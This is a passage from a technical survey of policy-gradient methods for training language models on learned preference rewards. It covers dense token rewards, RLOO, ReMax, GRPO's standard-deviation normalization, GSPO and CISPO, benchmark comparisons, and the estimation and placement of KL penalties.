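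The same results weaken the case for conventional critics. VC-PPO beat GRPO by only 0.2 points, compared with the 6 to 10 points Yuan and colleagues found on AIME with a larger model. Shan and colleagues cite other recent alternatives, including estimating advantages for segments of text and using a token-level baseline that needs no learned critic.

### Rewards within the answer

A developer can also give rewards throughout the answer instead of predicting a single final score. Without discounting, the objective depends only on each answer's total reward, so a dense reward leaves the optimum unchanged if its total equals the original score plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Potential-based shaping, for example, adds $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ at every token, where $\Phi$ is any function that is zero at the end of the answer. These terms sum to $-\Phi(x)$, where $x$ is the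 prompt.

In 2023, Wu and colleagues deliberately used rewards that changed which policy was optimal. Annotators marked irrelevant passages, factual errors and missing information in answers to complex questions. The team trained a separate reward model for each type of problem and gave PPO a weighted sum of the models' scores, some of which arrived after a phrase or sentence. Human evaluators found fewer errors in the resulting answers than in those from a model trained with a single preference reward. Developers can also adjust the weights, for example to value completeness over brevity.

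In 2024, Chan and colleagues split the reward model's score among tokens according to how much attention its last layer paid to each one. PPO learned faster and more stably on sentiment, summarization and dialogue tasks, and the method needs no new labels. The rewards still add up to the original score, so the optimum is unchanged, but the gradient isn't exactly right. PPO ignores rewards that came before a token, which is correct only if the token can't affect them. Here it can, because the attention weights depend on the finished answer.

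Zhong and colleagues, also in 2024, took token rewards from a model trained with DPO. Each token earns $\beta \log(\pi_{\text{DPO}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and PPO then trains on these rewards. They reported gains over ordinary PPO of 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard, both of which use AI judges. Substituting the token rewards into the closed form for the optimum gives

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\log(\pi_{\text{DPO}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})} = \pi_{\text{DPO}}.$$

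With these rewards alone and the same $\beta$, perfect optimization would return the DPO model. Any improvement on DPO therefore has to come from a different penalty, an additional reward or imperfect optimization. This optimum is the same as the one under the original reward model only if DPO's implicit reward matches that model's scores up to a constant for each prompt.

Another option is to group tokens into short phrases and treat each phrase as one action, as MA-RLHF (2024) does. With five-token groups, a 500-token answer becomes 100 decisions, and at $\lambda = 0.95$ the final reward's weight on the first decision rises from about $10^{-11}$ to 0.006. The reward is the same, so the optimum doesn't change. In tests on summarization, dialogue, question answering and code generation, MA-RLHF reached the same performance as ordinary PPO 1.7 to 2 times faster.

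Yin and colleagues (2025) instead trained a reward model to score segments of text, using preferences between whole answers, and normalized the scores by position. Both steps can change an answer's total reward, and therefore which policy is optimal. Their method was competitive on three chat benchmarks.

Learned dense rewards carry a risk of exploitation that critics largely avoid. Shan and colleagues argue that models which reward intermediate steps are easy to exploit, while a critic only supplies a baseline and leaves the objective unchanged. As the GAE example shows, the objective is exactly unchanged only at $\lambda = 1$. But a critic keeps training on the policy's actual returns, which can correct its errors, and a frozen reward model gets no such correction.

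### Do preference rewards need token-level credit?

Methods that compare whole answers to the same prompt work well without assigning credit to individual tokens, partly because the gradient concentrates on tokens the policy was uncertain about, even when every token gets equal credit. For a token with probability $p$, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$. Per unit of advantage, this gradient is 0.01 for a token the policy chose with probability 0.99 and 0.7 for one it chose with probability 0.3.

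In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) analyze the signal that backpropagation carries from later tokens to earlier ones. This signal exists because attention makes the probability of a later token depend on the network's internal states at earlier positions. They prove that if token sampling were differentiable, the signal would on average equal the value gradient, which describes how the expected reward would change if an internal state changed. Real sampling blocks part of the signal, but they argue that little is lost when the policy is confident about its next token.

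They tested the idea on checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. A score based on the theory correlated at about 0.60 with the gain from GRPO. With the model's starting reward added, the score correlated at 0.73 with the final reward. They call the setup partly toy-like. The model only had to copy one of four labels, and the reward was the probability of the correct one, so the experiment doesn't test credit assignment across a long answer.

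If all tokens share one advantage, backpropagation computes how earlier states affect the probability of later tokens, but it doesn't identify which token made the answer good or bad.

The best evidence for crediting individual tokens comes from mathematics with verifiable rewards, where one wrong step can make a long solution wrong. Preference scores often reflect qualities of the whole answer, such as tone or focus, and in those cases token-level credit may help little. Beam and Rufus-Air improved with GRPO on learned rewards. The dense-reward studies report gains on preference tasks, but mostly over PPO, whose critic may have been poor.

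Starting without a critic therefore seems reasonable for ordinary chat answers. Token-level credit is more promising when a preference depends on an identifiable part of a long answer, such as one false claim in a report. None of these studies makes the fair comparison, which would test RLOO, PPO with a pretrained critic, and sampled values on the same preference reward with equal compute.

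## Policy gradients without a critic, from REINFORCE to GRPO

At the start of an answer, a critic predicts the policy's average reward on the prompt. A developer can estimate that average without a critic by sampling several answers to the prompt and averaging their rewards. This avoids training a second network and keeping it in memory. Subtracting the average from each answer's reward also cancels the arbitrary offset that Bradley–Terry data leave in each prompt's scores. But the average doesn't estimate the value of a partial answer, so every token in an answer gets the same credit.

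### The mean of the other answers

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $K$ answers to a prompt and compares each reward with the mean of the others:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

The idea is older than its use on language models. Kool, van Hoof and Welling described it in 2019 under the title *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*

Leaving out the answer's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that answer, so the gradient is correct on average. (This fails if an answer's reward depends on the rest of its group, as when a judge ranks the answers against one another.)

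Suppose a developer subtracts the mean of the whole group instead. The baseline now contains $1/K$ of the answer's own reward, and the expected gradient shrinks to $(1 - 1/K)\nabla J$. It still points in the right direction. Lambert shows that the two advantages differ by a constant factor for every single answer:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = \frac{K}{K-1}\Big(R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} R_j\Big).$$

For four answers with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the group mean is 3:

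| Reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the other three | 3.67 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| RLOO advantage | −2.67 | −1.33 | 0 | 4 |
| Mean-only advantage | −2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

Each RLOO advantage is 4/3 times the mean-only advantage. With a fixed group size, this factor acts like a slightly higher learning rate, and the Adam optimizer cancels most of it by rescaling updates according to recent gradient sizes. The factor has a lasting effect only if the loss contains another term, such as a separate KL penalty, because it then changes the relative weight of the two terms.

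A better baseline is a weak reason to sample more than a handful of answers per prompt. If rewards for a prompt have variance $\sigma^2$ and the group has $K$ answers, the mean reward of the other answers has variance $\sigma^2/(K-1)$, and the advantage has variance $\sigma^2 K/(K-1)$. A perfect baseline would give variance $\sigma^2$, so the variance is twice as large with two answers, a third larger with four, and only 7% larger with 16.

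Finding rare successes is a stronger reason to use large groups. If the policy solves a problem once in 16 tries on average, a group of four contains no success 77% of the time, while a group of 64 contains none less than 2% of the time. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the gradient. When Chang and colleagues prepared questions for Rufus-Air's search agent, the policy failed all eight attempts on 15.5% of them and succeeded on all eight for 31.4%. They removed these questions, nearly half the total, before training. They used groups of 16 for reasoning and 64 for coding. A learned reward model rarely gives exact ties, so its groups almost always produce some gradient, whether or not the score differences reflect real differences in quality.

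Sampling a group of answers for each prompt doesn't have to increase the total amount of generation. A batch of 512 answers can cover 512 prompts once or 128 prompts four times, though using groups may reduce the variety of prompts in each batch.

### Baselines without a group

ReMax (2023) needs only two answers per prompt. The policy samples one normally and produces the other greedily, taking the most likely token at each step. The greedy answer's reward is the baseline. Because greedy decoding is deterministic, this baseline cannot depend on the sampled answer, and the gradient is again correct on average. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) lists ReMax, RLOO and GRPO as alternatives to PPO.

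ReMax's weakness is that the greedy answer may not be typical. In the example above, a greedy answer with a reward of 3 would give the same advantages as the group mean. A greedy answer with a reward of 5 would give advantages of −4, −3, −2 and 1, so the update would lower the probability of three of the four answers. The average gradient over many batches would still be correct, but the gradient from each batch would be noisier.

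*Token Buncher* (2025) describes REINFORCE++ as sampling one answer per prompt and normalizing rewards across the whole batch. This takes little compute, but it leaves each prompt's arbitrary offset in the advantages. With score gaps like those between Rufus-Air's preference datasets, almost every HH-RLHF answer in a mixed batch would get a negative advantage and almost every Arena answer a positive one. A developer can avoid this by subtracting the mean reward of each prompt's group of answers and using the batch only to set the scale.

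De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) point out in *Follow the Winners* that group baselines require every attempt to start from the same state. This is easy with a written prompt, but it may not be possible for an agent working on a live service, because the first attempt changes the service and restoring the old state can be impractical.

Their own method keeps past attempts in a buffer, repeatedly draws small random sets from it, and trains the policy to imitate the best few in each set. On agent tasks, including the puzzle game Sokoban, it matched GRPO and PPO and trained more stably than REINFORCE++. None of those tasks used human preferences. For ordinary chat prompts, a group of responses is still easy to collect.

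### What dividing by the spread changes

DeepSeek's researchers introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024 to train a mathematics model. It subtracts the group mean and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s_R}.$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $\bar R$ is their mean reward and $s_R$ is the standard deviation of their rewards. The rest of GRPO comes mostly from PPO. GRPO computes an importance ratio for each token and clips it, while RLOO does neither. GRPO also usually puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of in the reward.

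In the example, the population standard deviation is $\sqrt{3.5} \approx 1.87$, and the advantages become −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ and gives advantages slightly smaller in magnitude.

This division can't be absorbed into the learning rate, because every group has its own divisor. Suppose another prompt's answers score 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.06. GRPO assigns them the same advantages as the answers that scored 1, 2, 3 and 6, because the division removes the difference in the size of the gaps between scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those gaps determine how often a person would prefer one answer to another. A person would prefer the best answer to the worst 99% of the time in the group that scored 1 to 6, but only 51% of the time in the other group.

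On the other hand, normalization can help when a reward model ranks answers well but gives them nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues' theory predicts slow learning from such a reward. In the earlier three-answer example, GRPO would treat the compressed scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 the same as the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. This helps only if the small gaps reflect quality rather than noise.

For pass-or-fail rewards, the effect has a neat form. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the standard deviation in a large group is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the expected gradient is

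$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\big).$$

GRPO therefore maximizes a different function of the success rate. It weights a prompt's gradient by 2 when the policy succeeds half the time, and by about 4.1 when the policy either succeeds or fails only once in 16 tries.

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", stops dividing by the standard deviation and only subtracts the group's mean reward to compute the advantage. It also changes how the loss averages over tokens. Lambert describes the choice of whether to divide as a trade-off. Dividing gives more weight to prompts whose rewards barely vary, but these include hard problems where one or two answers finally succeed, and a developer may want to learn as much as possible from them.

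### A noisy judge

Rufus-Air's search agent provides a direct test. The agent answers factual questions by searching the web, and an AI judge, Qwen3-32B, scores its final answer from 0 to 1 against a known correct one. The judge gives partial credit for some answers and sometimes scores the same answer differently. The reward therefore comes from an automated check that is not fully reliable, rather than from human preferences.

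Chang and colleagues worked out what normalization does in this setting. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ answers in a group succeed, and a gap $\Delta$ separates their reward from that of the failures. The mean-only advantage of a success is $\Delta(G-k)/G$. Dividing by the sample standard deviation gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{(G-k)(G-1)}{kG}},$$

and $\Delta$ has disappeared. For groups of 16:

| | Mean-only advantage of a success | After division |
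|---|---|---|
| One success, margin 1.0 | 0.94 | 3.75 |
| One success, margin 0.1 | 0.09 | 3.75 |
| Eight successes, margin 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

If only one answer in a group earns an extra 0.1 in partial credit, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent, it counts as much as the only correct answer in a group would, and almost four times as much as a correct answer in an evenly split group. Lopsided groups were common because the team had kept questions that the policy solved in only one to three of eight attempts.

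The team then trained two versions that differed only in this setting. The mean-only run scored higher on held-out questions at every matched evaluation, ranging from 55.8 to 64.8, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 for the normalized run. The normalized policy's randomness also increased faster, without a corresponding gain in accuracy.

Each version was run only once, so chance could explain some of the six-point gap, but the result fits the algebra. The same mechanism should operate with a scalar reward model, because its small score differences are also unreliable. This is an inference, since Chang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison in their final RLHF stage. An exact checker produces less noise to amplify, and the extra weight on hard problems may then be worth having.

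### Changing the ratio for large sparse models

Shen and colleagues sort changes to policy-gradient methods by whether they alter the reward signal or how sampled text enters the update. Dr. GRPO belongs to the first kind. Two other successors to GRPO, both from 2025, keep its group-based advantage but change the importance ratio.

The motivation came from large mixture-of-experts models. After an update, the model may send the same token through different experts, and the token's probability can jump even though the weights have barely changed. According to Lambert, token ratios can then become erratic. A token with a large ratio can dominate the update if its advantage is negative, or contribute nothing to it if its advantage is positive.

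Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) computes one ratio for the whole answer:

$$\rho_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|},$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a 500-token answer becomes three times as likely and the others don't change, the ratio is $3^{1/500}$, or about 1.002. The odd token neither dominates the update nor drops out of it. GSPO then clips the ratio as PPO does, so when an answer as a whole has drifted too far, all its tokens stop contributing together. Averages stay much closer to 1 than individual ratios, so the clipping range has to be far narrower than PPO's usual 0.2.

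Lambert also argues for GSPO on the grounds that when a reward is given for a whole answer, the correction should apply to the whole answer too. This is somewhat persuasive, but GSPO takes a root of the ratio, so it does not apply the exact correction. In the earlier example of an answer whose true ratio is about 145, GSPO's ratio is only 1.01. In practice $\rho_i$ works better for measuring how stale an answer is than for reweighting it.

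Clipped importance sampling policy optimization (CISPO) keeps a ratio for each token but changes what clipping does. Its objective adds up terms of the form

$$\text{sg}\big(\text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\, A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where sg, for stop-gradient, means that the optimizer treats the clipped ratio as a fixed weight. Suppose the upper limit is 1.2, and a token with an advantage of +2 has reached a ratio of 1.3. PPO gives it no gradient. CISPO gives it a weight of $1.2 \times 2 = 2.4$, compared with 2.6 if nothing were clipped. This helps most with rare but important tokens, such as the word that begins a correction in a chain of reasoning. Their probabilities can easily rise by more than 20% in one step, and PPO would then ignore them for the rest of the batch.

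The drawback is that CISPO keeps pushing a token's probability in the same direction after its ratio has passed the clipping limit. With a lower limit of 0.8, PPO stops lowering the probability of a token with an advantage of −2 and a ratio of 0.7, but CISPO keeps lowering it with a weight of −1.6. Zhang and colleagues' experiments on the Countdown puzzle give some reason for concern, since training became unstable when they kept the ratios but no longer dropped the gradients of clipped tokens. However, they left the ratios unbounded, and their 3-billion-parameter model was much smaller than the models CISPO was designed for.

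A team can also treat the cause directly by recording which experts the model uses while generating answers and reusing those choices during training. This let Chang and colleagues train a 106-billion-parameter sparse model with GRPO. Lambert cautions that researchers have studied GSPO and CISPO less in small experiments, where their benefits may also be smaller. A developer training a small dense model on a learned reward has little reason to start with either.

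### Comparisons under learned rewards

The case against PPO for preference training began in 2024, when Ahmadian and colleagues ran experiments in which a plain policy gradient and RLOO both beat it. In one of those comparisons, the PPO model's answers were suspiciously short (see the section on PPO). In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) found Ahmadian and colleagues' argument persuasive but their search over settings somewhat limited.

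Their own benchmark, run at Google Research, covers more than 3,500 training runs. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a learned reward on summaries and dialogue, trying three values for each of three settings per algorithm. A 7-billion-parameter judge then compared the best version of each model with the supervised model on 200 prompts. The win rates for five of the algorithms were:

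| | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| Actor-critic | 56% | 59% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |

The team didn't invent any of the five methods, so this test is more neutral than most. With 200 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about three points. GRPO's lead over PPO on summaries is too large to be chance, but the results for GRPO and REINFORCE with a baseline are too close to rank.

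Actor-critic training, which uses a critic but not PPO's clipping, did about as badly as PPO. Plain REINFORCE, which has no baseline, beat both. This suggests that the critics were the weak part. The PPO search covered learning rates, KL weights and sampling temperatures, but not how the critic was initialized or pretrained, which Yuan and colleagues found can determine whether PPO works at all.

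Another weakness is the judge, whose accuracy Spangher and colleagues put at 70%. If it were wrong 30% of the time regardless of which model wrote the better answer, no model could score above 70%, yet GRPO scored 75%. Either the judge was more accurate on these pairs or its errors favoured the trained model. The benchmark also left out RLOO.

A smaller test from 2026 found less difference between PPO and GRPO. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Importance Sampling*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts from HH-RLHF, with scores from an open reward model, and ran each method three times:

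| | Reward | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.211 ± 0.046 | 0.434 ± 0.054 |
| GRPO | 0.236 ± 0.023 | 0.778 ± 0.153 |
| RGPO, the team's own method | 0.243 ± 0.056 | 0.364 ± 0.019 |

GRPO reached a slightly higher reward than PPO, but the difference is well within the variation between runs. GRPO also diverged nearly twice as far from the reference model, because PPO had a penalty for divergence and GRPO did not, although GRPO normally includes one. GRPO's divergence was still climbing at the end of training.

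RGPO replaces the importance ratio with a smooth gate between 0 and 1, and Sun and colleagues present it as the best method on both reward and divergence. Its lower divergence looks real, but its lead in reward doesn't, because that lead is smaller than the variation between runs. The only measure of quality was the reward model used for training, so we can't tell from the test which method produced better answers.

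The gaps between methods are also small in tests without preference rewards. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports a reward of 0.567 for PPO and 0.575 for GRPO after 250 steps on Countdown with a 3-billion-parameter model. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), RLOO averaged 65.7% and GRPO 65.3% at locating the right item on a computer screen, and the paper does not claim that either is better. GRPO and RLOO also finished within half a point of each other in Shan and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

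Given the algebra, RLOO and GRPO should perform this similarly when most groups have a similar spread of rewards. Their results should differ more when the spread varies widely and small gaps between rewards are mostly noise, as often happens with a learned reward model. No experiment described here compares them under those conditions. Until one does, the mean-only advantage seems the safer default for preference training, with clipping added if each batch is used for more than one update.

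## Measuring and applying the KL penalty

The KL divergence in the RLHF objective is an average over every possible answer, so no one can compute it exactly for a language model. Training software estimates it from the tokens the policy samples and computes a gradient from the estimate, but this gradient can be wrong even when the estimate is correct on average.

### Three estimators

For a sampled token, let $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy, given the same preceding text. The three common estimators are

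$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

They go back to Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post about measuring the divergence. Here they are for a vocabulary of three tokens:

| | A | B | C | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | | |
| Reference | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | | |
| $k_1$ | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.173 | 0.57 |
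| $k_2$ | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.10 |
| $k_3$ | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.173 | 0.11 |

The averages are over tokens sampled from the policy, and the true divergence is 0.173. $k_1$ is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the divergence cannot. $k_2$ is much less noisy but slightly biased. $k_3$ adds $u - 1$ to $k_1$, which cancels most of the noise. The added term averages zero because the average of $u$ under the policy is $\sum \pi_\theta\,(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta) = 1$.

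$k_3$ has low noise only when the policy and the reference are close. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.5, $k_1$ is −6.2 and $k_3$ is 493. The problem is worse for whole answers. When an answer's log-probability is 10 nats higher under the reference than under the policy, $k_2$ is 50 and $k_3$ is about 22,000. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses $k_2$ for this reason.

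Averaging over the whole vocabulary at each position can also reduce the noise, and the models already compute the probabilities this requires. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes an estimator of this type. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba interpolate between the exact sum and the sampled estimate. Both methods still depend on the text the policy sampled before each position.

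### Why the placement matters

The penalty can go in the reward or in the loss. PPO and RLOO usually subtract $\beta k_1$ from the reward, where it is just a number that weights the policy gradient. GRPO usually adds $\beta k_3$ to the loss and differentiates it directly.

For any estimator $k$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[k\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla k\big].$$

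The first term reflects changes in how often the policy samples each token, and the second reflects changes in $k$ for a given token. Putting $k$ in the reward produces only the first term. Putting it in the loss produces only the second, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed. The full gradient includes both terms, unless one of them is zero.

For $k_1$, the second term is $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta]$, which is zero for the same reason that baselines don't bias the policy gradient. The first term is therefore the whole gradient, so putting $k_1$ in the reward is correct. If $k_1$ is in the loss, its gradient doesn't depend on the reference model and is zero in expectation, so it only adds noise.

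The derivative of $k_2$ is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, the same as $k_1$ gives in the reward. So although $k_2$ is a biased estimator, it has the correct gradient when used in the loss, provided the samples come from the current policy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present this equivalence as new in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, but Tang and Munos (2025) had derived $k_2$'s gradient a few months earlier in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

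The derivative of $k_3$ is $(1 - u)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta$. Its average is

$$-\sum \pi_\theta\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta = -\sum \pi_{\text{ref}}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta = \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

so GRPO's usual penalty minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction. For the three-token example, the expected gradients with respect to each token's logit are:

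| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in reward, or $k_2$ in loss (correct) | 0.260 | −0.217 | −0.043 |
| $k_1$ in loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $k_3$ in loss | 0.250 | −0.250 | 0 |
| $k_3$ in reward | 0.010 | 0.033 | −0.043 |

Training moves each logit against its gradient. The correct penalty lowers the logit of A, which the policy samples more often than the reference does, and raises the logit of B, which it samples less often. Putting $k_3$ in the loss has nearly the same effect. But putting $k_3$ in the reward lowers B's logit, moving the policy further from the reference. This happens because $k_3$ is positive whichever way a token has drifted, so subtracting it from the reward discourages the policy from sampling B.

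The two workable penalties differ more as the policy drifts from the reference. When a token is 100 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, the correct weight on $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is 4.6, but $k_3$ in the loss gives 0.99. When the token is 100 times less likely, the correct weight is −4.6, but $k_3$ gives −99. Liu and colleagues point out that $k_3$ therefore restrains the policy too weakly in the first case and can cause explosive updates in the second.

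Using $k_3$ in the loss also changes the optimum. In the earlier three-answer example at $\beta = 1$, the intended penalty gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, while $k_3$ in the loss gives 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48 if the whole answer counts as one action.

### Effects on later tokens

An early token also affects the divergence at later positions. PPO's penalty in the reward accounts for this, because the penalty on each token includes the log-ratios from its position onward, but a token-by-token loss cannot. In the PPO example with log-ratios of 0.5, 3.0 and 1.5, the first token's weight is 5.0 with $k_1$ in the reward but only 0.5 with $k_2$ in the loss. The two methods are exactly equivalent only when the whole answer is a single action.

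Putting the penalty in the reward causes a different problem with GRPO. If all 16 answers in a group are correct, their rewards are equal, and the prompt should add nothing to the reward part of the gradient. But if the software first subtracts a KL penalty from each reward, the rewards differ slightly because the answers' divergences differ. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards then turns these small differences into full-sized advantages, however small $\beta$ is.

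*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this ordering changes GRPO's objective and reports that it led to collapse. The paper's method computes the advantage from the reward alone, then subtracts, for each token, $\beta$ times the sum of log-ratios from that token onward. On mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, this raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts, and the model drifted less than it did with penalties in the loss. RLOO avoids the problem because it doesn't divide by the spread.

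### What happened in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with verifiable rewards on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, using RLOO with five answers per prompt and values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1.

| | Expected gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in reward | Correct | Stable |
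| $k_1$ in loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| $k_3$ in reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ in loss | Opposite direction of KL | Stable |

With $k_1$ in the loss, Llama became unstable at three of the four values of $\beta$. In principle this setting is the same as having no penalty, so the added noise probably caused the instability.

Between the two stable configurations, $k_1$ in the reward scored higher. The average relative gains over $k_3$ in the loss were:

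| | Mathematics tests | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, $\beta = 0.05$ | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama | 15.94% | 3.65% |

The pattern reverses between the models, so the results don't show that a correct gradient helps most outside the training domain. The comparison also uses the same $\beta$ in both configurations, although it restrains the policy by different amounts in each. Lower values of $\beta$ gave better scores in both, so part of the gain may come from a weaker effective penalty.

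Tang and Munos compared the correct gradient with $k_3$ in the loss at equal divergence. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same kind of mathematics problems, with $\beta = 0.001$, and plotted reward against KL. The two methods produced similar curves, probably because the two directions of KL are nearly equal when the policy is still close to the reference policy.

The training curves differed when the models were far apart. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL divergence alone. The correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence steadily, while using $k_3$ in the loss reduced it only slightly. Including the effects on later tokens reduced it even faster than the token-level gradient did. This task has no reward, but the result suggests that the choice of estimator should matter more in long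 runs where the policy drifts far from the reference model.

Shah and colleagues also tested putting the penalty in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the product rule. Even $k_3$ then trained well, although it had led to collapse when used in the reward alone. All three configurations with correct gradients also beat $k_3$ in the loss. These results support the derivation.

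### When the samples are old

Large systems often generate answers and train at the same time, so the answers come from an older policy. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown puzzles at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where the level is roughly the number of updates the sampling policy may lag behind. They used Dr. GRPO with $\beta = 0.005$. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss, but unstable with $k_1$ in the loss, $k_3$ in the reward, or no penalty. The 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on mathematics at level 10, and $k_1$ in the reward again scored higher than $k_3$ in the loss.

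None of the four gradients is exactly correct on old samples. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, show that GRPO's penalty lacks an importance weight. The corrected term is $\rho\, k_3$, where $\rho = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the token's importance ratio. Differentiating both factors gives

$$\nabla(\rho\, k_3) = \rho\,\big(k_3 + 1 - u\big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta = \rho \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta.$$

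The unstable $u$ cancels, leaving the correct log-ratio as the weight. The correction helps even on fresh samples, where $\rho = 1$, because differentiating $\rho$ restores the missing term of the product rule. The correction still omits effects on later tokens.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using this corrected penalty in GRPO. DeepSeek found that plain $k_3$ gives noisy updates when a token's probability is much lower under the policy than under the reference. The report doesn't isolate the correction's effect on the finished model.

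### Fixed and adaptive coefficients

InstructGPT kept $\beta$ fixed at 0.02. A fixed coefficient defines a fixed objective, but the amount of drift it allows depends on the scale of the rewards. An adaptive coefficient aims for a chosen divergence instead. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted it after each batch in their 2019 experiments:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\,\Big(1 + 0.1\;\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\Big)\Big).$$

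The controller raises $\beta$ when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below. Each batch changes $\beta$ by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 batches, and the divergence can jump faster than the controller can correct it.

An adaptive coefficient makes runs with differently scaled reward models easier to compare, but the developer has to choose a target divergence, and the right target may change during training. Divergence adds up over tokens, so if answers grow longer, a fixed target for the whole answer allows less divergence per token. The controller also lowers $\beta$ whenever the policy is below the target, even if the reward model's scores are already misleading.

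### Resetting the reference model

In a long run, the penalty can eventually block further improvement. A developer can then replace the reference model with the current policy instead of lowering $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues do this after a fixed number of steps or when a moving average of the divergence passes a limit. Their reference is also the policy that sampled the answers, so the software can reuse the recorded log-probabilities and doesn't need a separate reference model in memory.

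With this method, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 52% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 47% for DAPO and 41% for GRPO at their best checkpoints. The method also changed the loss and the clipping, so the gain can't be credited to the resets.

Resets weaken the penalty in a way the closed form makes precise. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, the second round gives

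$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{2r/\beta},$$

which is the optimum for the original reference with $\beta$ halved. After $n$ rounds, the effective coefficient is $\beta/n$. Each round limits how far the policy moves, but nothing limits the total. Zhang and Ba replace the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy's weights, which follows the policy gradually instead of in jumps.

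### Training without a penalty

Dropping the penalty saves memory, avoids running the reference model on every answer, and lets the policy move further from its starting point. DAPO omits it, and Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models turn it off. In Shah and colleagues' test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without a penalty scored highest when the samples were fresh. This result didn't hold in their asynchronous runs, where the samples were stale and the penalty also helped keep training stable.

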